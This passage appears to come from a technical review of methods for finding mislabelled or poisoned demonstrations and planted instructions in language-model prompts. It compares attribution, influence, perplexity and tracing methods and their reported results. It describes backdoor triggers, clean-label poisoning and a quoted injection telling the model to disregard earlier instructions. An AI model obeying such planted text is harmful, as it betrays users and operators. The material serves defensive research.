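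Xie and colleagues say that their method is less robust on the census data, and suggest that this is because a flipped label there is less obviously wrong. Calling an insult "non-toxic" contradicts what the model learned about language in training. A flipped income label may only describe an unusual person, such as a graduate with a low income, which doesn't strongly contradict what the model learned. This explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it. Beta-DemoShapley did worse on the census data with both models, whereas plain DemoShapley did slightly better on it with GPT-J. Prior knowledge could also make flipped labels harder to detect, because a label that contradicts it may have little effect on the model's output.

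Every method gave the flipped examples a better average rank on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-J. Xie and colleagues attribute this to larger models being more sensitive to flipped labels. Both models are several generations old, so it is unclear how the methods would compare on current ones.

### Why leave-one-out fails in one study and works in another

In *DETAIL*'s test on language models, leave-one-out found wrong labels little better than chance. In Benihaddadene and colleagues' test on tabular models, it had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. Both studies flipped 20% of the labels, so the error rate can't explain the difference. But the studies differed in almost everything else, and neither isolated the cause.

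The number of queries is the most likely explanation. *DETAIL* used a single query, and many wrong labels may not affect the model's answer to it, while some may even help. Suppose the query is a positive review and the letter A stands for "positive". A negative review mislabelled A adds an A to the prompt, which could make the model more likely to answer A, the correct answer. With two classes, about half of the flipped labels would match the correct answer. Averaging over queries from both classes should largely cancel this effect.

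The results from Xie and colleagues fit this explanation. They measured accuracy on a set of development queries, and their leave-one-out scores had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.74 on language models. These are well below the figures for tables, but they suggest that leave-one-out has some use on text. The tests also used ordinary label words, larger pools and different models, so the extra queries may not be the only reason.

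The type of model could matter too. Deleting a demonstration from a text prompt shifts all the later ones and changes the balance of labels, and either change may affect a language model's output whether or not the deleted label was correct. Tabular models learn from labelled rows throughout their training and generally treat the rows as an unordered set, so the effect of a deletion may depend more on the label itself. Repeating *DETAIL*'s experiment with 1, 10 and 100 queries per prompt could test these explanations.

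### Fewer runs of the model

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) combines three shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out scores. The first is to store and reuse the model's internal calculations. Deleting demonstration 15 leaves the calculations for the first 14 unchanged, so the model has to process only the text that follows. If the demonstrations are equally long, this would save about half the computation on average.

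AttriBoT can also score the context in stages, deleting whole groups first and then single parts only within the groups that matter. With 1,000 demonstrations in 40 groups of 25, testing all the groups and then every member of the top two would take 90 deletions instead of 1,000. If two flipped copies are in the same group, deleting the group also exposes them. But a group with one harmful and one helpful demonstration may seem to have no effect, and the search would then skip both.

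Finally, one can compute the scores with a smaller model instead of the large one. The correlations that Chang and Jia measured suggest choosing a model from the same family, but even then its scores may agree only moderately with the large model's.

Together, these shortcuts can make leave-one-out 300 times faster, so scoring the context takes a thirtieth of the time the model needs to write its response. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel report that the resulting scores are closer to the large model's true leave-one-out scores than those of earlier methods. But even a perfect approximation of leave-one-out would give each of the two flipped copies a score of zero.

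Regression can reduce the cost of resampling. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Valuing Training Data via Causal Inference for In-Context Learning*, treat each example as a treatment in a randomised experiment. They draw a probability p of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, include each of the 1,000 examples in the pool with that probability, and measure accuracy on validation queries. The score of example i is its average marginal effect:

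Vᵢ = E[ Q(S ∪ {i}) − Q(S) ]

Here Q is the measured performance and S is a random subset that excludes i. If p were drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, this would equal the Shapley value. A single regression on 100 subsets, each in ten random orders, estimates the effects of all 1,000 examples.

The regression has ten times as many unknowns as subsets, so it can't determine the effects without further assumptions. Zhou and colleagues assume that only a few examples matter and add a penalty that pushes most scores to zero. This works for choosing good examples. Their prompts beat randomly chosen ones by 14.1% on average and the best competing method by 5.2%. The assumption is less well suited to finding errors, since many wrong labels with small effects could all score zero.

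With the printed settings, the subsets would contain 100 to 400 examples on average, but the input length was 256 tokens. Zhou and colleagues say they truncate subsets that are too long, so most of the examples counted as present in the regression may never have reached the model.

The next table compares the number of prompts each method has to test. The model must run on every validation query for each prompt, so with 100 queries the number of runs is 100 times the figure in the table.

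| Method | Number of examples | Prompts to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 20 in the prompt | 21 |
| Shapley values from 50 random orders | 20 in the prompt | about 1,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 20 in the prompt | 1,048,576 |
| Influence, Nguyen and Wong | 400 in the pool | at least 230 to 1,200 |
| Average marginal effect, Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 in the pool | 1,000 |
| Conditional accuracy, Chang and Jia | 1,000 in the pool | 40,000 to 100,000 |

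Two methods from 2026 try to reduce the computation needed for Shapley values. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) trains a separate model to predict how useful a set of passages is, then uses its predictions to estimate Shapley values from 50 random orders of the passages. For ten passages this takes about 500 evaluations, roughly half the 1,024 needed for an exact calculation. For twenty it would take about 1,000 instead of more than a million. The model's prediction error adds to the sampling error, so sampling more orders can't make up for a poorly trained model.

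*ShapleyOG* (2026) is a general-purpose estimator based on Gaussian processes, a flexible form of regression. Its tests include budgets of 4,096 and 8,192 evaluations, on problems with 13 to 111 parts. If each evaluation meant testing a prompt on 100 validation queries, the smaller budget would require about 410,000 runs of the language model. A developer could justify that for a fixed prompt used for millions of queries, but not for a prompt that a retriever assembles for each query.

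## Screening the pool of examples before a prompt is built

When the prompt changes with every query, it is more practical to score the whole pool once and deal with the worst examples before retrieval. This also lets the developer compare each example with hundreds or thousands of others instead of nineteen. The drawback is that a score for the pool can't show what an example does in a particular prompt.

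### Influence in a small model trained on the pool

The classical influence function needs parameters that depend on the examples, and a developer can get these by training a small model on the pool. Askari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions*, do this with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model small enough to train as a classifier with little compute. After ten training passes over the pool, they compute each example's influence on the loss over a labelled validation set. The method assumes that the validation labels are correct. It can detect any fault that raises the validation loss, and these faults are mostly wrong labels.

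The hard part of the calculation is inverting the Hessian. One of their two methods, DataInf, replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses:

((1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and λ is a small constant. Each inverse on the right has a simple exact formula, so the computer never has to invert a large matrix. The other method, LiSSA, approximates the inverse in many small steps and usually takes longer.

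Askari and colleagues tried two ways of using the scores. Pruning deletes the 10% of the pool with the most harmful influence, and a retriever then picks the examples most similar to the query. Averaging keeps the whole pool, rescales influence and similarity to run from 0 to 1, and picks the examples with the highest mean of the two. They measured similarity either as the cosine between sentence embeddings or with BERTScore, which matches the individual words of two texts.

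The tests used four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language benchmarks, with 20% of the pool's labels flipped. MRPC and QQP ask whether two texts mean the same, QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and SST-2 whether a film review is favourable. These are the accuracies of Llama-2-13B, in percent:

| How the examples were chosen | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 | QQP | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
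| At random | 70.4 | 69.6 | 86.2 | 70.9 | 74.3 |
| Cosine | 72.3 | 68.2 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| BERTScore | 71.3 | 74.6 | 80.4 | 71.4 | 74.4 |
| Cosine, after random pruning | 70.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 69.4 | 73.7 |
| Cosine, after pruning by DataInf | 69.4 | 69.8 | 84.0 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
| Cosine, after pruning by LiSSA | 68.9 | 68.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 | 73.7 |
| Cosine averaged with DataInf | 75.5 | 74.8 | 89.8 | 67.8 | 77.0 |
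| Cosine averaged with LiSSA | 70.6 | 75.8 | 86.4 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| BERTScore averaged with DataInf | 74.3 | 69.6 | 90.6 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
| BERTScore averaged with LiSSA | 73.3 | 73.4 | 93.6 | 69.2 | 77.4 |

Averaging improved results by about three points overall, but not on every task. Pruning by influence did no better than deleting 10% of the pool at random.

The scores were nevertheless good at finding wrong labels. Depending on the task, 54 to 90 of the 100 examples that DataInf ranked most suspicious had flipped labels, as did 66 to 96 of LiSSA's top 100. Random selection would find 20. Askari and colleagues suggest that pruning removes examples that help despite their wrong labels. A simpler explanation is that pruning 10% of a pool with 20% wrong labels leaves at least half of the errors in place. Averaging steers the choice away from a much larger part of the pool.

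Another likely reason is that the wrong labels did little harm, so removing them could help little. On MRPC, accuracy with randomly chosen examples was 70.1% with 10% of the labels flipped, 70.4% with 20% and 70.8% with 30%. Averaging may therefore have worked by finding useful examples rather than by avoiding wrong labels. A run on a pool with no flipped labels would have tested this. The result also depends on the weights. With one unequal weighting of LiSSA and BERTScore, accuracy on MRPC was only 56.6%.

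Askari and colleagues also tested the method against backdoors. A backdoor makes a model give an answer of the attacker's choice whenever the input contains a trigger. One attack used an innocuous inserted sentence as the trigger, and the other used a Biblical writing style. The figures are the percentages of SST-2 reviews that Llama-3-8B wrongly gave the attacker's label:

| Defence | Inserted sentence | Biblical style |
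| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Five demonstrations from clean data for the same task | 69.4 | 32.0 |
| Demonstrations chosen by DataInf and BERTScore | 58.2 | 10.9 |

The paper reports an average reduction of 32.89%, which doesn't follow from these figures. More importantly, the test doesn't show that influence scores can identify poisoned examples. The results give only the attack's success, not how many poisoned examples the scores identified. The method also drew its demonstrations from a broad pool that wasn't specific to the task. Random demonstrations from that pool might have weakened the attack too, but the comparison doesn't include them.

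### Does influence in a small model carry over to a large one?

A small model can help find wrong labels in examples meant for any larger model, but it may not predict how much harm those labels will do in the larger model's prompt.

The best evidence that results carry over from small models to large ones comes from training. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten datasets and compared how the choice of data changed their losses. The losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated highly with those of models with 760 million, which took 175 times as much computation to train. The correlation was weaker for the smallest models, with 40 million parameters, on two question-answering benchmarks, and it could be weak for individual test questions even when it was strong on average. In image classification,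 attribution scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's behaviour almost as well as its own scores did, but neither set of scores predicted it well (rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21).

In all these experiments, both models trained on the data, but when the examples go into a prompt, only the small model trains on them. M.S., Van and Wu (2024) argue in *In-Context Learning Demonstration Selection via Influence Analysis* that influence should still carry over. They reason that removing an example with many near-copies changes little in any model, whereas removing an isolated example matters more. They concede that no theory yet connects this to in-context learning.

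They tested the idea by training a three-layer classifier on embeddings from Llama-2-7B and computing influence in the classifier. The task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical. With 16 demonstrations, Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 74.8% with the most helpful examples, 73.5% with examples from the middle of the ranking and 69.8% with the most harmful ones. With 32 demonstrations, the gap between the most helpful and most harmful examples grew to almost nine points. Scoring took 10 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for Nguyen and Wong's resampling and more than 80 hours for Chang and Jia's.

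So the small classifier's scores contained some information about the large model's behaviour. But if isolation raises influence, a rare example with a correct label can get an extreme score, as the sarcastic review did with the ridge surrogate. Someone looking for errors could mistake such an example for a mislabelled one.

Askari and colleagues compared scores from the small model, RoBERTa, with scores from a large model's gradients. The task was to pick three useful examples from a mixture of 28 tasks, with no planted errors. Combined with BERTScore, RoBERTa's scores led to slightly higher accuracy for Llama-2-13B (71.2% against 70.0%) and Llama-3-70B (82.4% against 81.8%), and slightly lower accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B (75.6% against 75.9%). Combined with cosine similarity, the large model's gradients did better on Llama-3-70B (83.3% against 82.3%). These differences are too small and inconsistent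 to show which scores work better. The comparison was also uneven, because they didn't fine-tune Llama-2-13B, and only a small group of its parameters had nonzero gradients.

A developer can reasonably use a small model to search for wrong labels, but shouldn't expect it to predict which correct examples will hurt a different model's performance. Chang and Jia's usefulness scores barely agreed between GPT-J and OPT-13B.

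### Perplexity among similar examples

Attribution is worth its extra complexity only if it beats simpler checks. One such check is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

PPL(z) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁))

Here z₁ to z_T are the tokens of an example, including its input and answer. A wrong answer usually raises the perplexity, but so does a difficult subject or unusual wording. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plots perplexities for correct and incorrect answers, and the two groups are only slightly apart.

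The method compares each example that the retriever picks only with its neighbours. It finds the four most similar examples in the pool and sorts all five by perplexity. If the retrieved example falls in the higher-perplexity half, the method replaces it with its nearest neighbour from the lower-perplexity half. This assumes that similar texts are about equally hard for the model and that most answers in the pool are correct.

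Gao and colleagues planted two kinds of wrong answers. Take a question about the smallest unit of an organ, to which the correct answer is "cells". An unrelated wrong answer would be "Earth", and a plausible one would be "tissues". The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from Llama-2-7B on science questions, before and after they added the ranking:

| Wrong answers in the pool | Unrelated, before | Unrelated, after | Plausible, before | Plausible, after |
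| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 59.6 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 67.8 |
| 40% | 45.8 | 57.4 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| 60% | 29.3 | 48.1 | 49.5 | 56.3 |

With no planted errors, the score was 68.6 before screening and 70.1 after. The method helps less with plausible errors, which are closer to the mistakes that people and language models make. It also depends on a capable model. On average over six tasks with 60% unrelated errors, it added 5.2 points for a model with 6.7 billion parameters but only 0.5 for one with 1.3 billion.

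These scores measure performance on the task, so they don't show how many wrong answers the ranking detected. As a detector, it would flag far too many correct examples, because it replaces about half of the retrieved examples even when the whole pool is correct. These replacements do little damage here because the new examples are similar to the old ones. On the clean pools, some scores rose slightly and others fell by up to about two points.

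The method assumes a mostly correct pool, but it still helped when 60% of the answers in the pool were wrong, because it needs only one correct example to switch to. If errors are spread at random, a group of five contains at least one correct example 92% of the time at a 60% error rate, but only 41% of the time at 90%. Accordingly, the average gain with similarity-based retrieval fell from about ten points at 60% unrelated errors to less than one at 90%.

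Perplexity is less suitable for examples with one-word labels. Suppose a review has 60 tokens and a wrong label lowers the probability of the last token from 90% to 10%. The example's perplexity then rises by less than 4%, and two similar reviews could easily differ by more than that. Scoring only the label, given the review, would avoid this dilution. Gao and colleagues still found that their ranking improved accuracy on film reviews and news topics when a retriever picked the examples, and that label noise barely mattered when the examples were chosen at random.

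### A score for pools that are mostly wrong

*Dual Debiasing for Noisy In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Liang, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that doesn't need correct neighbours in the pool. The score starts with the model's average loss per token on the answer y, given the question x, and corrects it in two ways.

The first is for familiar answers. A model may find "Paris" likely after almost any question, so Liang and colleagues divide the loss by the loss on the same answer without the question:

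R(y | x) = L(y | x) / L(y)

A low ratio means that the question makes the answer easier to predict. The second correction is for the subject. In their tests with Gemma-2B, correct answers that were dates had higher ratios than correct answers that were sports teams, and some looked as bad as wrong sports teams. They therefore pair each question with random answers y′ from a large text collection and compute

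cleanliness = average of R(y′ | x) / R(y | x)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that random answers to a question have an average ratio of 0.9. A correct answer with a ratio of 0.25 then gets a score of 3.6, while a wrong answer with a ratio of 0.8 gets 1.1. The comparison uses artificial wrong answers instead of other examples from the pool, so the score doesn't depend on how much of the pool is wrong.

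Liang and colleagues decide which examples to delete by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores. They treat the lower curve as the examples with wrong answers and delete every example that probably belongs to it. They report that the remaining examples often work about as well as a fully correct pool, and that the method still works at very high error rates.

The method assumes that the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to a random one. It is therefore suited to detecting wrong answers that are unrelated to the question, but it could miss plausible ones, such as the name of the wrong team in answer to a question about a basketball champion. Its threshold could also be unreliable in a pool with few or no errors, because the procedure fits two curves whether or not there are two groups.

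### Correcting labels instead of removing examples

A developer with some trusted data can train a model to repair the pool. Kang and colleagues assumed that the labels were correct in a subset containing 10% of the training data, or about 370 to 900 examples in each of their three tasks. They trained a BERT classifier on this subset and used it in four ways. Correction replaces every label with the classifier's own. Weighting keeps the labels and adds the word "high" or "low" to show the classifier's confidence in each. Reordering puts the doubtful examples first, since models tend to give more weight to later ones. Selection drops examples if the classifier's confidence in their label is below 0.3.

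The main method, rectification, uses a version of GPT-2 trained to read ten demonstrations at once and output a corrected list of labels, so it can use the other demonstrations as evidence when correcting each label. In paraphrase detection with half the labels wrong, rectification raised GPT-Neo's accuracy from 51.5% to 76.2%, close to the 78.4% it had with correct labels. For Llama-2-7B, averaged over error rates from 0% to 50%, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 77.2% in paraphrase detection, from 47.2% to 49.5% in five-level sentiment and from 63.7% to 70.2% in hate-speech detection. The simpler methods were less reliable. Reordering and selection did badly in paraphrase detection because the classifier was poor at that task.

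Rectification did not reliably make the labels more accurate. With 10% of the labels wrong, 90% were correct to begin with. After rectification, 95.1% were correct in hate-speech detection and 90.3% in paraphrase detection, but only 67.3% in five-level sentiment, where rectification introduced far more errors than it removed. Many of these errors may be confusions between neighbouring grades such as "good" and "great", which would explain why the repaired labels still worked as demonstrations. Even so, the repaired labels should not overwrite the originals in a shared pool.

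All these methods detect only mismatches between the label and the text. They can't repair corrupted text, and the classifier won't correct a harmful reply that suits its request.

### Relabelling by a strong model

The most obvious alternative to attribution in 2026 is to have a strong model read every example in the pool and either relabel it or judge whether it is acceptable, which takes one run per example. No published study seems to compare this with attribution on the same pool. Askari and colleagues compare their method with random choice and text similarity. Kang and colleagues use trained classifiers, which are the closest substitute for a strong relabelling model.

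If a strong model can label a task's examples with about 95% accuracy, flagging the labels it disagrees with is probably a better way to find errors than attribution. As a rough calculation, suppose a pool of 1,000 examples with two classes has 200 wrong labels, and the model is 95% accurate regardless of the labels in the pool. It would disagree with 190 of the wrong labels and 40 of the correct ones, so 83% of the examples it flagged would be errors, and it would miss only ten. On MRPC, 83% of DataInf's 100 most suspicious examples were also errors, but if the pool was MRPC's full training set of 3,668 pairs, those 83 were only about 11% of all the errors.

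The result could be the opposite on a task that suits the strong model less. If the model agrees with the correct labels only 75% of the time, it would flag 150 wrong labels and 200 correct ones, for a precision of 43%. This can happen when the labels follow a company's own rules or when the label words are arbitrary letters. A small model trained on the pool can learn such conventions, so influence scores are most likely to outperform the strong model on these tasks. Giving the strong model the written labelling rules or some trusted examples would narrow the gap.

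Automatically replacing labels with a model's predictions is riskier than flagging suspect labels. If 5% of the pool's labels are wrong and the model is also wrong 5% of the time, replacing every label leaves the error rate unchanged. The new errors would also be more consistent, because one model made them all, and Bodner found that consistent errors do much more harm than scattered ones.

A judge could detect faults other than wrong labels, such as a cookie notice in place of a review or an answer that helps with a burglary, even if every other example in the pool is just as bad. Its instructions must cover such faults, though, because a judge asked only for a new label would return only that. The judge is also vulnerable to planted instructions, because it reads text that an attacker may have written. The introduction of Liang and colleagues' paper contains a real case, a planted sentence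 telling the reader to disregard earlier instructions and give only a positive review. A poisoned example could include a similar sentence. Numerical scoring avoids this particular risk because it has no instructions to override.

### Poison with a correct label

Most of these checks miss clean-label poison because they measure how well a label fits its text. If an attacker changes the wording of a favourable review but keeps the label "positive", the small classifier still predicts "positive", so the example's error and loss gradient are both small. A confident relabelling model also predicts "positive", so rectification doesn't change the label. The poisoned example can therefore rank among the safest-looking in the pool when examples are ordered by label consistency.

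Influence on a validation set can in principle reveal an altered example if the example raises the loss on the validation queries. A backdoor may not raise it, because it takes effect only when its trigger appears, and ordinary validation queries don't contain the trigger. The alteration may also affect the large model but not RoBERTa.

A score can detect the poison only if it depends on the input text. Gao and colleagues use the perplexity of the input and answer together, which an awkward synonym or an out-of-place inserted sentence would raise. The score from Liang and colleagues measures only the answer's loss, so it largely discards this signal. Their change makes the score better at finding wrong answers but probably worse at finding this kind of poison. Fluent poison, such as a well-written review in Biblical style, might pass either check.

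The spectral signatures method uses only the input. It turns each text into an embedding and finds the direction v in which the embeddings vary most. Each example's score is |zᵢ · v|, where zᵢ is its standardised embedding, and the method removes the examples with the highest scores. This assumes that the poisoned texts are a minority and that the attack has moved them in a common direction. The same trigger sentence in 50 reviews could produce such a direction, but a few examples with unrelated changes would not. A cluster of legitimate reviews about an unusual subject could also look just like an attack.

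Jhuma and Faisal applied this filter to 50,285 social media posts, in the study whose measured damage may come from simulated predictions. The attack kept every label, so its synonym replacements are clean-label poison, but its inserted negations can change the sentiment and so make the label wrong. The filter was set to remove roughly the top 2%, and these were the results:

| Poisoned posts | Posts flagged | Reported detection rate | Accuracy after filtering |
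| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12,571 (25%) | 874 | 6.95% | 46.67% |
| 25,142 (50%) | 874 | 3.48% | 46.67% |
| 37,713 (75%) | 874 | 2.32% | 46.67% |
| 50,285 (100%) | 874 | 1.74% | 46.67% |

The detection rate is the number of flagged posts (874) divided by the number of poisoned posts, which treats every flag as correct. Even if they all were, the filter would have missed at least 93% of the poisoned posts. If it had flagged posts at random when a quarter were poisoned, only about 218 of the 874 flags would have been correct, and the study doesn't report whether it did better. The accuracy after filtering is the same at every poisoning level, including the one with no clean posts left, so it isn't evidence that the filter helped.

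A better test would use embeddings from the model that answers the queries, since Koh and Liang's altered pictures were easier to tell apart in the network's own features than in pixels. A general-purpose text encoder, like the one in the health study, may give two synonyms nearly identical embeddings even if swapping them changes the target model's output. A strong judge that reads only the text could find nothing wrong with it for the same reason.

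## Tracing poisoned passages in long prompts

No check on a pool catches every bad text, so the first sign of one may be a strange answer. Google's AI search summaries once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because the model's prompt included a joke from Reddit. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to introduce context traceback, or finding the parts of a prompt that contributed most to a given output.

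The passages being traced can be anything a system adds to a prompt, rather than labelled examples: retrieved documents, tool descriptions or an agent's stored notes, for instance. The search starts from a single output that looks wrong, so it needs no validation queries and can measure how each passage affects the probability of that output. But a person or a tool has to notice the output first. *AttnTrace* mentions developers' tests, users' complaints, fact-checking software and attack detectors as ways to do this. *PIShield* (2025), a paper on detecting prompt injections, also treats tracing as a step after detection.

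### Fitting a linear model to random deletions

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, usually split the context into sentences and learn how the output depends on them:

1. Delete a random subset of the sentences, giving each an even chance of staying.
2. Run the model on what is left and record p, the probability it now gives to the original output.
3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and therefore suits a linear model better.
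4. Repeat, then fit a linear model that predicts this value from which sentences were present.
5. Use the weight of each sentence as its score.

The fit uses LASSO, a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Zhou and colleagues used a similar regression on a pool of demonstrations. In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. The assumption that only a few parts matter is more plausible when a prompt contains a planted instruction than when it contains many small label errors.

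When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the context, the planted text had the highest attribution score more than 95% of the time. They suggest having a person inspect the few highest-scoring sources.

Copies are a problem for this method too, though a smaller one than for leave-one-out. Suppose k passages are each enough to produce the wrong output. One of them affects the output only when the random deletion has removed all the others, which happens with probability 1/2^(k−1). Before the penalty, its weight is therefore that fraction of its full effect, or one half with two copies and one sixteenth with five. The penalty can easily push such a small weight to zero.

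### Searching by repeated splitting

Like AttriBoT, TracLLM saves work by scoring groups of passages before single ones. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it does the following:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups, which gives eight groups of 25.
2. Score each group by its effect on the probability of the output.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
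4. Split each remaining group in two and return to step 2, until every group is a single passage.

The search takes about six rounds, each with at most ten groups. TracLLM runs it with three scores and keeps each passage's highest result. The scores are leave-one-out, the probability of the output when the group is the only context, and a modified Shapley value.

The modification is to measure a group's contribution in random orders and average only the largest fifth of the results. This helps when passages matter only in combination. "Alice is taller than Bob" does little to support the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie" until "Bob is taller than Charlie" is also in the prompt, so the orders in which it comes first lower its average. The change also helps with copies, which lower each other's ordinary Shapley values. If five passages each suffice to produce the output, each one enters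 the prompt before the other four in a fifth of the orders, so the average over the largest fifth is its whole effect. In one test with five planted passages, the change raised the precision and recall of the search with Shapley values from 0.78 to 0.90.

*TracLLM* also proves that the search with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage if two conditions hold. The output must appear exactly when at least one of these passages is present, or exactly when all of them are, and the search must return at least as many passages as there are to find. Real models don't meet the first condition exactly. For example, the probability of an output also changes with the length of the context, whichever passages it contains.

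### Averaging the strongest attention weights

Both methods run the model many times on different parts of the context, and TracLLM can take several minutes per output. AttnTrace reads the model's attention weights instead:

1. Draw 40% of the passages at random.
2. Run the model on the instruction, these passages and the original output.
3. For each token in a passage, average the attention weight it gets from the output's tokens, over all layers and attention heads.
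4. Score the passage by the mean of its five highest token values.
5. Repeat with 30 random draws and average the scores.

Step 4 uses only five tokens because the model seems to collect information about a whole sentence at a few of its tokens, such as full stops.

The random draws address a different problem, which *AttnTrace* calls attention dispersion. In each head, the weight on token j is

αⱼ = exp(βⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(βᵢ)

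where βⱼ measures how well the token matches what the head is looking for. The weights add up to 1. If m tokens match equally well, none of them can have a weight above 1/m. Planted passages that all push for the same answer tend to contain such similar tokens. In an experiment that kept the length of the context fixed, the highest weight on any planted token fell as the number of planted passages rose.

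Lower weights don't change the ranking within a single head, because a larger sum shrinks every weight in the same proportion, but averaging over heads can change it. Suppose one head divides its attention equally among five planted passages, giving each 0.2, while another always gives 0.3 to the same harmless passage and nothing to the planted ones. On average, each planted passage scores 0.10 and the harmless one 0.15. In a random draw of 40% of the passages, a planted passage shares the first head's attention with only 1.6 others on average, so its average weight there rises to about 0.46. Its score in the draws that include it is then 0.23, which ranks it above the harmless passage.

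The formula adds noise by dividing each passage's total by all 30 draws instead of by the number that contained the passage. A passage appears in 12 draws on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so chance variation in this count typically changes its score by about a fifth. Dividing by the number of appearances would remove this effect.

### How well the methods find planted text

*TracLLM* and *AttnTrace* use the same main test. On three datasets, the attacker inserts an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five random places in a long document, which is cut into 100-word passages. On three others, a retriever picks 50 passages from a database that contains five planted passages supporting a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B answers about 100 questions per dataset, and each method flags five passages. The table shows one dataset of each kind, MuSiQue (with documents of about 11,000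 words) and HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, precision equals recall because the method flags as many passages as the attacker planted.

| Method | Instructions (MuSiQue), precision | Recall | Seconds | False passages (HotpotQA), precision and recall | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 0.04 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Asking the model for its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
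| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), learns how much weight to give each attention head. Recall on MuSiQue could hardly exceed 0.82 for any method, because some planted instructions spanned two passages and there were about six poisoned passages to find.

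AttnTrace ranked first or tied for first in accuracy on all six datasets, and it was much faster than TracLLM. ContextCite did worse here than in its own test, even with 500 runs per output. The five copies are a likely reason, since they shrink each weight to a sixteenth. They also explain most of leave-one-out's failure.

Running the model on each passage alone found the planted instructions as well as TracLLM did, in a hundredth of the time. This worked only because each planted passage was enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. *TracLLM* also tested attacks split between two passages that were both needed to produce the wrong answer, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. Testing each passage alone then found only 14% of the planted instructions and 36% of the false passages, compared with 95% and 91% for TracLLM. In the same kind of test, AttnTrace found 98% and 99%.

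Asking a model for its sources compares better with attribution methods when the model is stronger. GPT-4o found 88% of the planted false passages on HotpotQA, more than TracLLM did, but its recall fell to 55% when the passages also contained text discouraging it from citing them.

These results look much better than those of the long-prompt stress test, partly because a ranking can succeed when only a few passages stand out. The planted text was also decisive and repeated five times.

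Deleting the traced passages usually stopped the attack. *AttnTrace* planted an instruction three times in MuSiQue documents and tested ten answering models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5. The attacks succeeded in 38–86% of cases before deletion and in at most 3% afterwards. For the closed models, the attention weights came from running Llama-3.1-8B on the output, so a maintainer doesn't need access to the answering model's internals.

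The methods return a fixed number of passages, however many are bad. With a single planted instruction, TracLLM found 93% of the affected passages, but about four of every five passages it returned were harmless. If there are more bad passages than the method returns, the maintainer can delete the first five, check whether the output changes, and search again if it doesn't. With ten planted instructions, this took 2.1 searches on average and cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. RAGOrigin instead sets an adaptive threshold by clustering the scores, according to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026).

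Most of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on the frontier models of late 2026. However, *AgentTracer* (2026) compares a specialised tracing system with general-purpose agents. The specialised system located the point where an attack entered an agent's run in 94% of cases. Codex and OpenClaw, which traced the attacks directly with no special method, did so in about 70% and 69% of cases.

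### Tracing first, then classifying

Detectors of planted instructions often fail on long texts, but tracing can shorten the text they have to read. *AttnTrace* tested this on MuSiQue by passing only the three highest-scoring passages to existing detectors. Given the whole context, DataSentinel flagged every document, clean or poisoned. With tracing, it flagged 6% of the clean documents and missed 0% to 21% of the successful attacks, depending on the type of attack. The AUROC of another detector, AttentionTracker, rose from 0.70 to 0.95 on the simplest attack with tracing.

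The monitor in *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) finds the three places in the context with the highest attention and keeps about 200 tokens around each. It gives these passages to a second language model, along with the user's task, the agent's action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. The rules allow harmless instructions that the task requires. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the monitor cut one attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46% to 1%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 62% to 58%.

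Most of this improvement came from the second model. The paper includes a version in which the monitor reads the whole context, without tracing. These are the success rates of the attacks, in percent:

| Test | No defence | Monitor without tracing | Monitor with tracing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents with tools (AgentDojo) | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Code completion | 32 | 10 | 3 |
| Summaries of reports | 86 | 6 | 6 |
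| Summaries of news | 81 | 5 | 5 |
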